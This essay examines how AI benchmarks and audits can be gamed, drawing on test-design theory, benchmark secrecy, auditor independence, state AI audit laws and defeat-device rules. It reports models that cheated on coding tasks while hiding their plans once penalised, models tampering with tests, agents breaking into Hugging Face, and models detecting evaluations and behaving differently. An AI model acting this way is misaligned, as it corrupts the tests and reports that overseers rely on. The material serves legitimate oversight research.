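Drawing at random matters less here than keeping the list from the builder. If the tester published all its English and Spanish questions and then drew one at random, the builder would prepare for all of them and still ignore Bengali. Drawing a few tasks at a time helps because it reveals the list slowly.

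The effect of hiding a test therefore depends on what the builder believes about the tester, and the tester usually can't observe those beliefs. A builder that suspects the tester knows only English will train its system for English, even if the tester keeps this secret.

### How quickly the secret leaks

A leaderboard that runs every week may also reveal some of its tasks every week. Let |F| be the number of tasks people need, m the number of tasks revealed so far, and B the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. The loss is how far the builder's model falls short of the best one for society. Truong and colleagues prove that:

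loss ≤ 4B · m / (m + |F|)

The fraction m / (m + |F|) is the weight the builder gives to what it has seen, rather than what it originally expected. If there are 900 tasks and the builder has seen 100, that weight is 10%.

The loss is an average of differences between two models' scores, so it cannot exceed B. The bound is therefore informative only while it is below B, which requires 4m < m + |F|, or m < |F|/3. If the tester reveals 10 of 900 tasks per round, the bound reaches B after 30 rounds.

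The bound in the proof can be halved. The loss is at most B times the total difference between the weights the builder gives the tasks and the weights they should have, and that total is at most 2m / (m + |F|). The tighter bound stays informative for 90 rounds instead of 30.

A tester can slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but this makes the scores noisier. The table assumes 900 tasks, each of which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and uses the published bound.

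| Tasks revealed per round | Standard deviation of a score | Rounds until the bound reaches B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 300 |
| 10 | 16 points | 30 |
| 50 | 7 points | 6 |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 |

The bound also assumes that the builder starts out believing the test matches what people need, as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks. A builder with a weaker belief would learn faster. If its initial belief counted for only 90 tasks, then after ten rounds of 10 tasks it would give more weight to what it had seen than to that belief.

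The tester can make up for leaks by adding tasks in areas where its list has few, for instance after users complain about failures the test didn't predict. In the theory, this can eventually remove most of the loss. But adding tasks is slow. HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds each year.

Truong and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used a statistical analysis to describe how much each question drew on eight underlying skills. The simulated tester knew 90 of the 400 questions in a pool, and those 90 needed only four of the skills. The simulated builder had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

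The model never became as useful as it could have been when the test was published, no matter how many questions the tester released. When the test was secret, a builder that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample questions came close to the best possible result. In repeated rounds, the loss grew faster when the tester revealed more questions. When the tester kept correcting its list, the loss peaked and then fell.

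The main chart of repeated rounds shows losses of no more than about 0.006, on a scale where the models' usefulness ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The simulation supports the direction of the effect but gives little reason to think leakage does serious harm. It also involved no training, and the simulated builder behaved as the theory assumes.

### When announcing the test works better

In this game the builder always uses its whole training budget, so secrecy can redirect its effort but can't reduce it. The economist Edward Lazear, in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), considers people who may decide not to make the effort. He compares a test to a speed trap. If the police announce which roads they are watching, drivers slow down only there. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the risk of a fine is too small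 to slow down for.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose a standard covers 100 kinds of dangerous request, the test samples 10 of them, and doing well on each sampled kind is worth 50 to the builder. If the sample is secret, each kind has a 10% chance of being tested, so training on it is worth 5 on average. The builder will train on all 100 kinds if each costs less than 5, and on none if each costs more. If the tester announces the 10 kinds, the builder will train on those 10 if each costs less than 50.

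Secrecy is therefore far better when training costs little, because it produces 100 kinds of good behaviour instead of 10. When each kind costs 20 to train, secrecy produces none and an announcement still produces 10. Lazear concludes that testers should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning hard. A tester could also keep the test secret and raise the stakes. If doing well on each kind were worth 500, the builder would again train on all 100.

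Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote him in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* and set out when the argument holds. They also describe how, after *U.S. News* published the exact weights in its formula for ranking law schools, some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates.

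In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer says it will choose at random which task to reward more. Suppose a tester does the same with coding and safety, flipping a coin after the builder has finished training to decide which gets a weight of 9 and which gets 1. A builder that puts 10 units of effort into coding alone scores either 90 or 10. A builder that splits the effort equally scores 50 either way. Both choices average 50, but a builder that dislikes risk will choose the equal split.

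This works only if the builder dislikes risk enough. Ederer and colleagues also show that announcing the weights is better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, or if the employer doesn't much need the two kinds of work together. A company that enters dozens of benchmarks loses little from bad luck on one of them, so a coin flip may hardly affect what it does. It would have more reason to balance its work before a single test that decides whether it can release a product.

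Uncertainty also leads workers to want higher pay, because they take on more risk. AI testers don't usually pay builders, so a builder that dislikes the odds may refuse to take a voluntary test. The 2025 paper *Multi-dimensional Test Design* finds that randomisation has no value in its model of an agent who can influence a test's outcome. Together, these results support secrecy only for particular tests and builders.

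### Tests that builders can fake

Keeping the questions secret does little against a defeat device, which only has to detect that a test is under way. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use Volkswagen-style emissions cheating as an example. They assume that everyone knows the test, that a builder can secretly falsify its inputs, and that larger falsifications cost the builder more.

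Their solution is to set the pass mark above the level the tester really needs. Suppose a system is safe enough at 70 points, approval is worth 100 to the builder, and the builder loses 5 of that for each point it fakes. The builder will fake at most 20 points, because beyond that it would lose more than approval is worth. If the tester sets the pass mark at 90, a system that is really at 69 fails because it would need 21 faked points. A system that is really at 70 needs only 20, so every system that is safe enough passes and no others do.

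The scheme has the unpleasant side effect of making honest builders fake too. A builder with an adequate system at 75 has to spend 75 on faking to reach 90.

It also depends on faking being expensive. If each faked point cost only 2, builders would fake up to 50 points, and the tester would need a pass mark of 120 on a scale that ends at 100. The tester's best option would be to set the mark at 100 and approve some failing systems at random, so that their builders don't bother to fake. The builder of a system at 60 would have to spend 80 to fake a pass, so a 20% chance of approval without faking would be enough to deter them, but few safety regulators could defend such a rule in public.

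If faking takes no effort and carries no penalty, a test of this kind gives no useful information unless the tester can detect the faking. Practising on similar questions takes little effort, so a higher pass mark probably wouldn't help much with a typical public benchmark. The model better fits a defeat device that could lead to heavy fines. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that testers who can also measure how much a builder has faked can do better by making a good result count for less as the faking increases.

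Repeating the test creates a further difficulty, because a bad agent may keep imitating a good one. In Cetemen and Dilmé's *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), a tester keeps an agent on probation until the tester is ready to approve or reject it. A bad agent can imitate a good one for as long as it is willing to make the effort, and it gains more by imitating when the test is more informative. The tester can therefore learn only from tests that are too weak to make imitation worthwhile. If imitation is easy and delay is harmful, the tester does best to decide at once without testing.

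A tester that can commit to a plan in advance keeps testing at the same intensity throughout probation, even when it has become almost certain about the agent. Without that commitment, it would be tempted to stop early. For an AI regulator, this is an argument for fixing a schedule of new tests beforehand and keeping to it even after a run of good results.

### Secret questions on the builder's servers

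Large organisations have kept test questions secret for decades. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe two examples in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The College Board guards the live questions of the SAT, the American university admissions test, and supervises test-takers. NIST tests face recognition software from many companies on images the companies never see, and often keeps the images secret after the test.

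Commercial language models are harder to test this way. Most builders sell access to a model without handing it over, so the tester has to send every question to the builder's servers. The builder can record all of them, and some may end up in later training data.

In the leakage bound, m should therefore include every question the tester sends, even if the tester publishes none of them. With 900 tasks, one run of a 300-question test would bring the published bound to its limit. The tester keeps the answer key, but the builder can pay experts to work out the answers.

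Testers can reduce the exposure by using each question only once, or by hiding the test among ordinary traffic, sent from an account the builder can't identify. They can also run the model on computers outside the builder's control, if the builder agrees. Otherwise, they have to rely on the builder's promise not to keep the questions.

A developer that never sees a test's questions can still train a model on similar tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that modern reinforcement learning tasks increasingly look like benchmarks. Harbor, a platform for running evaluations, is also used for training. Keeping a test set hidden prevents a model from memorising the questions, but the model may still have trained on tasks that closely resemble them.

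Secret questions can also measure something slightly different from public ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six builders, 13 benchmarks and many kinds of customer. They measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers it was most relevant to. When they switched all the benchmarks from public to private, the gap shrank on 10 and grew on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

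The clinical benchmark was meant mainly to test knowledge, but its secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the simulated builders were better at. Scores rose, but the models became no more useful to doctors. The researchers set these differences between public and secret questions by hand, so the simulation can't show how often real tests have them.

It also gives little evidence that secrecy deters gaming. In runs where fixed rules controlled the builders, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently, and very little came from builders changing what they trained. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for others to test on real leaderboards.

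### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Keeping a test secret does not stop a developer from building a system to pass it if the developer has a copy. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Truong and colleagues mention it as an example of OpenAI's investment in high-quality benchmarks, and in their theory it is good for a developer to be well informed. But the investment also gave OpenAI access to a test that people used to judge its models.

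Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping a holdout set to check the results.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can keep a promise not to train on a test and still raise its model's score by using the test to choose between trial versions. Readers who saw the o3 result before the disclosure could not have known that the test was less secret than it seemed.

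A holdout set helps only if it is large enough. If a model solves 25% of the problems in a 50-problem holdout set, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The model could therefore score noticeably higher on problems its builder had seen, and the difference could still be due to chance.

### The case for openness

Keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes. Engineers could find the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tests. If a company builds a private benchmark and sells services to the AI developers it ranks, outsiders can't easily tell whether the questions favour its customers.

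In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken*, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions and answers private, but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board already does this with the SAT, hiding the live questions but publishing the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. *The Benchmark Ceiling* similarly argues that testers can be open about their procedures without exposing live questions.

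When a test has legal consequences, the people it affects may have a right to know more about how it works. The US Federal Reserve runs annual stress tests to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. For years the Fed published the recession scenarios but not the full models it used to estimate the losses. It argued that a bank with the full models could rearrange its holdings to improve its result without reducing its risk. It also worried that banks would copy the Fed's models and stop developing their own views of risk.

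Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, objecting that it used secret models to set binding requirements without public comment. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and to invite comments before making major changes to them. In February 2026 it decided to keep the existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

The banks have a strong argument, because a bank can't challenge a mistake in a calculation it isn't allowed to see. An AI company that failed a mandatory safety test could make the same argument. But the Fed's earlier worry was also reasonable, because a bank that has both the scenario and the model can work out its result in advance, much like an AI developer that has both the questions and the answer key.

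AI testers may have an easier compromise. They can publish how they write and grade questions, release old questions after replacing them, and let a developer whose system fails see the questions it got wrong. Each disclosure uses up some questions, so the tester must be able to afford new ones. Writing new questions for the hardest tests is getting more expensive, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, because only scarce experts can write ones that still challenge the best models.

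### Signals reserved from training

Developers can also keep a whole type of evidence out of training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. OpenAI says that the automated graders it uses in training don't see this reasoning. The model therefore gets no direct reward for reasoning that looks innocent, and a monitor that reads it later is more likely to find real problems.

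In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about it in its reasoning. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it largely stopped mentioning its plans but continued to cheat.

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders prevents only direct training on it. If engineers notice signs of cheating in the reasoning and keep adjusting the training until the signs disappear, they are still using the reasoning to shape the model. Training on the final answers may also affect the reasoning, because the same network produces both. A model that learns to sound reassuring in its answers might start to sound reassuring in its reasoning too.

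Builders should still fix the problems that monitors find, so they can't reserve every monitor for the final test. They could use some monitors throughout development and save another, which looks for different signs, for the finished model. If that monitor finds a problem, they can repair the model, but they will need a new monitor to check the repair.

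## Auditors whom the builder does not choose or pay

Secret test questions offer little protection if the builder can choose who asks them. A builder can hire a lenient auditor, show the auditor only part of the system, or refuse to let the auditor publish. An auditor that depends on the builder's fees also has a reason to keep the builder happy.

Consulting several auditors and publishing only the best verdict has much the same effect as rerunning a test until the system passes. A builder that knows the auditors' reputations can simply hire the most lenient one. Strict auditors then lose business, and some may relax their standards to win it back.

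Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from one client, expects to keep that client for ten years, and would lose it by reporting a failure. An honest report would then cost the auditor $1 million. If regulators catch one false report in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh that loss. An auditor can feel this pressure without being corrupt. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, auditors favoured their clients for much less.

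A builder can mislead even an honest, well-funded auditor by limiting its access. Volkswagen's laboratory emissions readings were accurate, but the laboratory tests didn't cover how the cars ran on the road. If a builder can block publication, the public sees only the favourable reports and can't tell a company that suppressed an unfavourable one from one that never had an audit.

### The experiment in Gujarat

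Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that changed these terms for some factories and kept them for the rest.

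The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size. Factories in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that didn't depend on the results.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors knew this would happen.
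- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but 59% did. If both figures describe the same factories, at least 56% of the reported passes were false.

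Across all the pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to do so, a rate of about 6%. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the treatment factories than on the factories that had hired them, so the reform didn't work just by bringing in more honest auditors.

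The treatment factories also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate reports.

Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show which mattered most. They seem to depend on each other. Random assignment removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, but a factory could still bribe whichever auditor it got. Repeat checks make a bribed report risky, but without random assignment each auditor would still depend on the factory for next year's work.

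### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, grade bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies and banks that sell the bonds have mostly paid, which is the arrangement that Gujarat's experiment removed.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities and needed the top rating, AAA, to sell them to cautious investors. A bank could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. It also knew roughly how their models worked, because the agencies published their methods and shared some of their software.

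Suppose a rating model uses only the borrowers' average credit score and requires an average of 680. A bank can meet that requirement with a pool of borrowers who all score 680, or with equal numbers who score 760 and 600. If borrowers at 600 are much more likely to default than those at 680, and borrowers at 760 are only slightly less likely to, the mixed pool is riskier, but both pools get the same grade. The bank can try different mixtures in the model until it finds the cheapest one that passes.

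The US government commission that investigated the crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Gaming doesn't explain all of those downgrades, because the models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to these securities, but the final law instead required the financial regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never adopted it.

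An independent agency that used the same published model would still have rated the mixed pool AAA. False reports are less likely when builders don't choose or pay their auditors, but an honest auditor who relies on a public benchmark will still report an inflated score. Auditors of AI systems therefore need secret or new tests as well as independence.

### Who lets outsiders test AI models

Outside testers usually examine a new AI model in the weeks before its release, through the company's servers and on terms the company has agreed to. METR, the nonprofit that caught models tampering with their tests, has done much of this work. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its 2025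 report on GPT-5 before publication.

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so payment is less of a concern. But developers give it early access to models voluntarily, so they can decide which version it sees and for how long. Some of its findings also reach the public through the developer's own report, as its results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Testers who get a pre-release model for only a few weeks can't examine everything. The company may keep training the model after they finish, and if they see only its answers, they can't tell whether the company trained it on scenarios like theirs. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these evaluators will be able to observe training, speak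 with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave METR this kind of access on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a fuller Reuters report, adds that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

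Without access to the architecture, METR could not look for the structural signs of consciousness that Birch proposes. Investigators could still study blackmail or sabotage using mainly transcripts and training records, although a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies' trade secrets can also be relevant to a model's risks.

METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge the redactions in public without revealing what they cover. These terms could have been worse, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

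Anthropic plans to give evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, has this level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

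Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, and it named the consulting company Accenture as its first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture published a damaging report, it might risk much more than its evaluation fee.

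Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. That would remove the fee, but the evaluator would still depend on the company for continued access. METR staffer Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

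### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the first pledges, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Illinois and California had already passed laws on AI auditors that summer, and California's state government proposed stronger rules in November. The table compares these measures with the Gujarat experiment.

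| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can examine | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, treatment group | Random assignment | Central pool | Emissions at the factory | The regulator |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company, regardless of the result | All materials reasonably necessary | The public, with redactions |
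| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, regardless of the result | No right of access in SB 813 | The company |
| California's November proposal | Possibly the state | The company | Whatever access is sufficient | Regulators, without redactions |

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, in which each company agrees to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The signatories will meet to set standards themselves. A company could therefore hire an auditor with which it has close business ties, show the auditor very little and keep the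 report private, without clearly breaking any of these commitments.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The terms are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill that the state senate passed. The company can't make payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the law. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report, and must describe and justify any redactions as far as it safely can.

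These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but auditors still have an incentive to please the company, which can pay the full fee for a critical report and hire someone else the next year. It also isn't clear whether a joint business group like Accenture's would count as a financial interest.

The Illinois audit also measures something narrower than whether a model is safe. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. If one company promises to run 20 demanding tests and completes 19, while another promises two easy tests and completes both, the auditor would have to report a deviation by the first company and none by the second. An auditor can find out a lot by checking promises, particularly if a company has dropped an inconvenient test, but the law doesn't require the auditor to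 test any model itself.

California and New York had earlier considered audits but dropped them. California removed independent audits, which were planned to start in 2030, as one of the changes that narrowed its 2025 law on advanced AI, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

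In September 2026, California instead passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, but a company that does can cite the audit if someone sues it for harm, and the court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to get an audit, but also a reason to prefer an auditor who will find nothing wrong.

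AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 nobody may audit compliance with California law without registering. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to open the register in 2027. The law's independence rule is broader than Illinois's. It covers any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, so an existing business partnership would be harder to defend.

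The legislature weakened the law's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars the auditor from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor can take a job there the week after the report.

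After consulting a panel of four experts, California's Government Operations Agency proposed going further in a November report. The state would set minimum safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also license the auditors, who would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The agency also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would be closer to the Gujarat reform than any of the other arrangements.

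None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it. Companies would apparently still pay the auditors, but that matters less if they can't choose the auditor or set the fee. A draft federal bill would instead have the government license auditors and let developers choose which to hire, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### Objections to independent audits

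Few people know enough about advanced AI models to audit them, and many of those who do already work for the companies. METR's team at Anthropic is a small fraction of the size of the staff whose work it examines. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Even with broad access, six people would probably spend much of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and they would tend to miss problems in areas they didn't have time to examine.

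The shortage also makes random assignment harder than it was in Gujarat. If only three organisations can do the work, each developer will get the same auditor again every few years, and each newly assigned team will have to learn the developer's systems. Random assignment would still help, because a developer could no longer punish a critical auditor by hiring another. A regulator could also keep each team in place for two or three years so that less of what it learns is lost, as long as the developer has no say in when the team leaves.

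Developers also worry about security. A thief who copied a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Every outsider with access is another person an attacker could bribe or hack. But auditors rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can work in the company's offices and on its machines, as METR does, or run tests on a locked-down server.

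Security rules can limit an audit. The Illinois bill lets a developer restrict copying and even note-taking. That may be sensible for the most dangerous material, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to support a disputed finding. A fair compromise might be to let auditors keep detailed notes on the company's premises, where a regulator could read them.

Audits can also be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That would be 0.08% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's threshold of $500 million, though it doesn't include the investigators' salaries. California officials estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million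 a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The largest developers can easily afford such sums, but a nonprofit often can't. OpenAI gave METR its access free of charge.

Relying on such gifts creates its own conflict of interest. An auditor may need the same company's generosity for its next investigation, and METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A central pool would solve the money problem if every large developer paid into it in proportion to revenue. An auditor could then buy computing from someone other than the company under investigation. Illinois could already use this arrangement to cover the costs of running its law, which the state can divide among large developers.

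Auditors can still be biased when builders neither choose nor pay them. A state agency might go easy on a large local employer, or pick a harsh auditor to look tough before an election. An organisation that exists to find dangers in AI may exaggerate them, out of conviction and because alarming findings attract donors. These biases may well be smaller than the bias that comes from depending on the builder, but no experiment has measured them in AI auditors.

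Repeat checks can limit errors in either direction. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the same model, and the regulator could publish how often the two agree. In Gujarat this was fairly simple, since anyone with the right instrument could measure the smoke. Two AI auditors who ask a model the same questions should also get similar scores. But they may disagree about whether those questions test safety well, and repeating the tests can't settle that.

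## Bans, access to records and penalties

METR can examine Anthropic's systems because Anthropic agreed to it. A company with something to hide could refuse, so a law on AI testing has to work even when developers don't cooperate. Regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in the car industry, where the law bans defeat devices.

### What the ban on defeat devices covers

US rules define an auxiliary emission control device as any part of a design that senses a condition such as temperature, speed or gear and uses it to switch or adjust the emission controls. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. The EU uses almost the same wording, as Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) show in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*.

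Neither definition requires the device to recognise a test. In 1995 the US government made General Motors recall 470,000 Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning or heating was on. The richer mixture dealt with a stalling problem, but it also made the cars pollute more in ordinary use than in official tests, which took place with the air conditioning and heating off.

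Both laws make exceptions for devices that work only while the engine starts, that are triggered by conditions the test already includes, or that protect the vehicle from damage or accident. European manufacturers relied heavily on the last exception. Many of their diesels had a "thermal window", software that cut back exhaust gas recirculation outside a certain range of air temperatures. Recirculation lowers nitrogen oxide emissions, but manufacturers said it could clog the engine in cold weather.

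European judges have since narrowed that exception. In December 2020, they ruled that preventing an engine from ageing or clogging doesn't justify a defeat device, according to the law firm Sidley (2021). The Court of Justice of the European Union later added that even a device that prevents a real hazard is lawful only if no other technical solution existed when the authorities approved it. A device that operates for most of the year in normal driving is illegal regardless, because the exception would otherwise apply more often than the ban. Insurance Journal (2022) reported Volkswagen's reply that its thermal windows began at 10°C, not the 15°C the court had stated, and that the ruling confirmed its legal position.

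Volkswagen also disputed the definition of a defeat device. Its representatives implied in evidence to a British parliamentary committee that exhaust gas recirculation wasn't part of the emission control system, which would mean that software that weakened it couldn't be a defeat device. Muncrief and colleagues point out that recirculation was the main way those cars controlled nitrogen oxides.

### Disclosure and checks on the road

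The US and EU laws differed much more in how regulators could enforce them. A manufacturer seeking US approval must list every auxiliary device, justify each one that weakens the emission controls, and explain why it isn't a defeat device. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can reject the explanation. When Muncrief and colleagues compared the laws in 2016, the EU had no similar procedure.

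The duty to disclose didn't stop Volkswagen from selling cars with secret software in the US for years, but it made the company's conduct easier to prove. When the EPA accused Volkswagen over its three-litre diesels in November 2015, the company at first denied that their software was a defeat device, but acknowledged that it had not followed the notification procedure. A regulator can prove that a device is missing from a list much more easily than it can prove what an engineer meant the code to do.

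US regulators can also check cars without relying on the manufacturer's account. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) lets the EPA look for a defeat device by testing any car under conditions that drivers could expect in normal use. If a substantial number of cars don't meet the rules, the agency can order a recall, according to the EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*.

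The EU adopted similar tools after 2015. Manufacturers have had to disclose their emission-control strategies since 2016. New models have had to pass a test on public roads since September 2017, although the first version allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Since 2020, national authorities have had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and the European Commission can run its own checks. Manufacturers can still write software that exploits the limits of a road test, which counts only trips within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style.

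The US has relaxed enforcement against defeat devices that owners add to their vehicles to gain power or mileage. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all criminal cases over the sale of these devices, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The department argued that the law treats such tampering only as a civil offence, but its own career prosecutors and EPA lawyers had rejected that theory.

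Civil cases continue, and they have always made up most of the enforcement. From 2020 to 2023 the EPA completed 189 defeat-device cases, 17 of them criminal, with over $61 million in penalties, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). But a seller can treat a civil penalty, unlike a prison sentence, as a business expense. The ban hasn't changed, but its effect depends partly on who is in office.

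### A defeat device that nobody installed

Ferrara wants to bring this approach to AI. Builders would have to compare their systems' behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, regulators would verify the results, and third parties could bring cases. A builder that engineered a defeat device would be strictly liable, meaning responsible even if it had been careful.

His definition covers only concealed switches, so a developer could avoid it by mentioning the switch somewhere in a long technical document. Meta's half-sentence about its "experimental chat version" might have been enough. US car law has already closed this gap, and an AI law would need the same rule. Under it, a car maker has to justify the device as well as disclose it, and the regulator can refuse to allow it.

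The bigger difficulty is that a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone installing that ability. In research Ferrara cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one example of ordinary use, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83). He also collected 30 cases in which AI systems behaved differently under evaluation, and classed 19 as emergent, meaning that they came from training rather than deliberate design. He didn't choose the cases to be representative, and researchers dispute some of them. Still, a ban limited to deliberately installed devices would probably miss many real cases.

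Ferrara leaves open who should be responsible for an emergent device. If the law required intent, nobody would be responsible. If it made builders strictly liable for every difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use, almost every builder might break the law, because none can yet reliably train a model not to notice tests.

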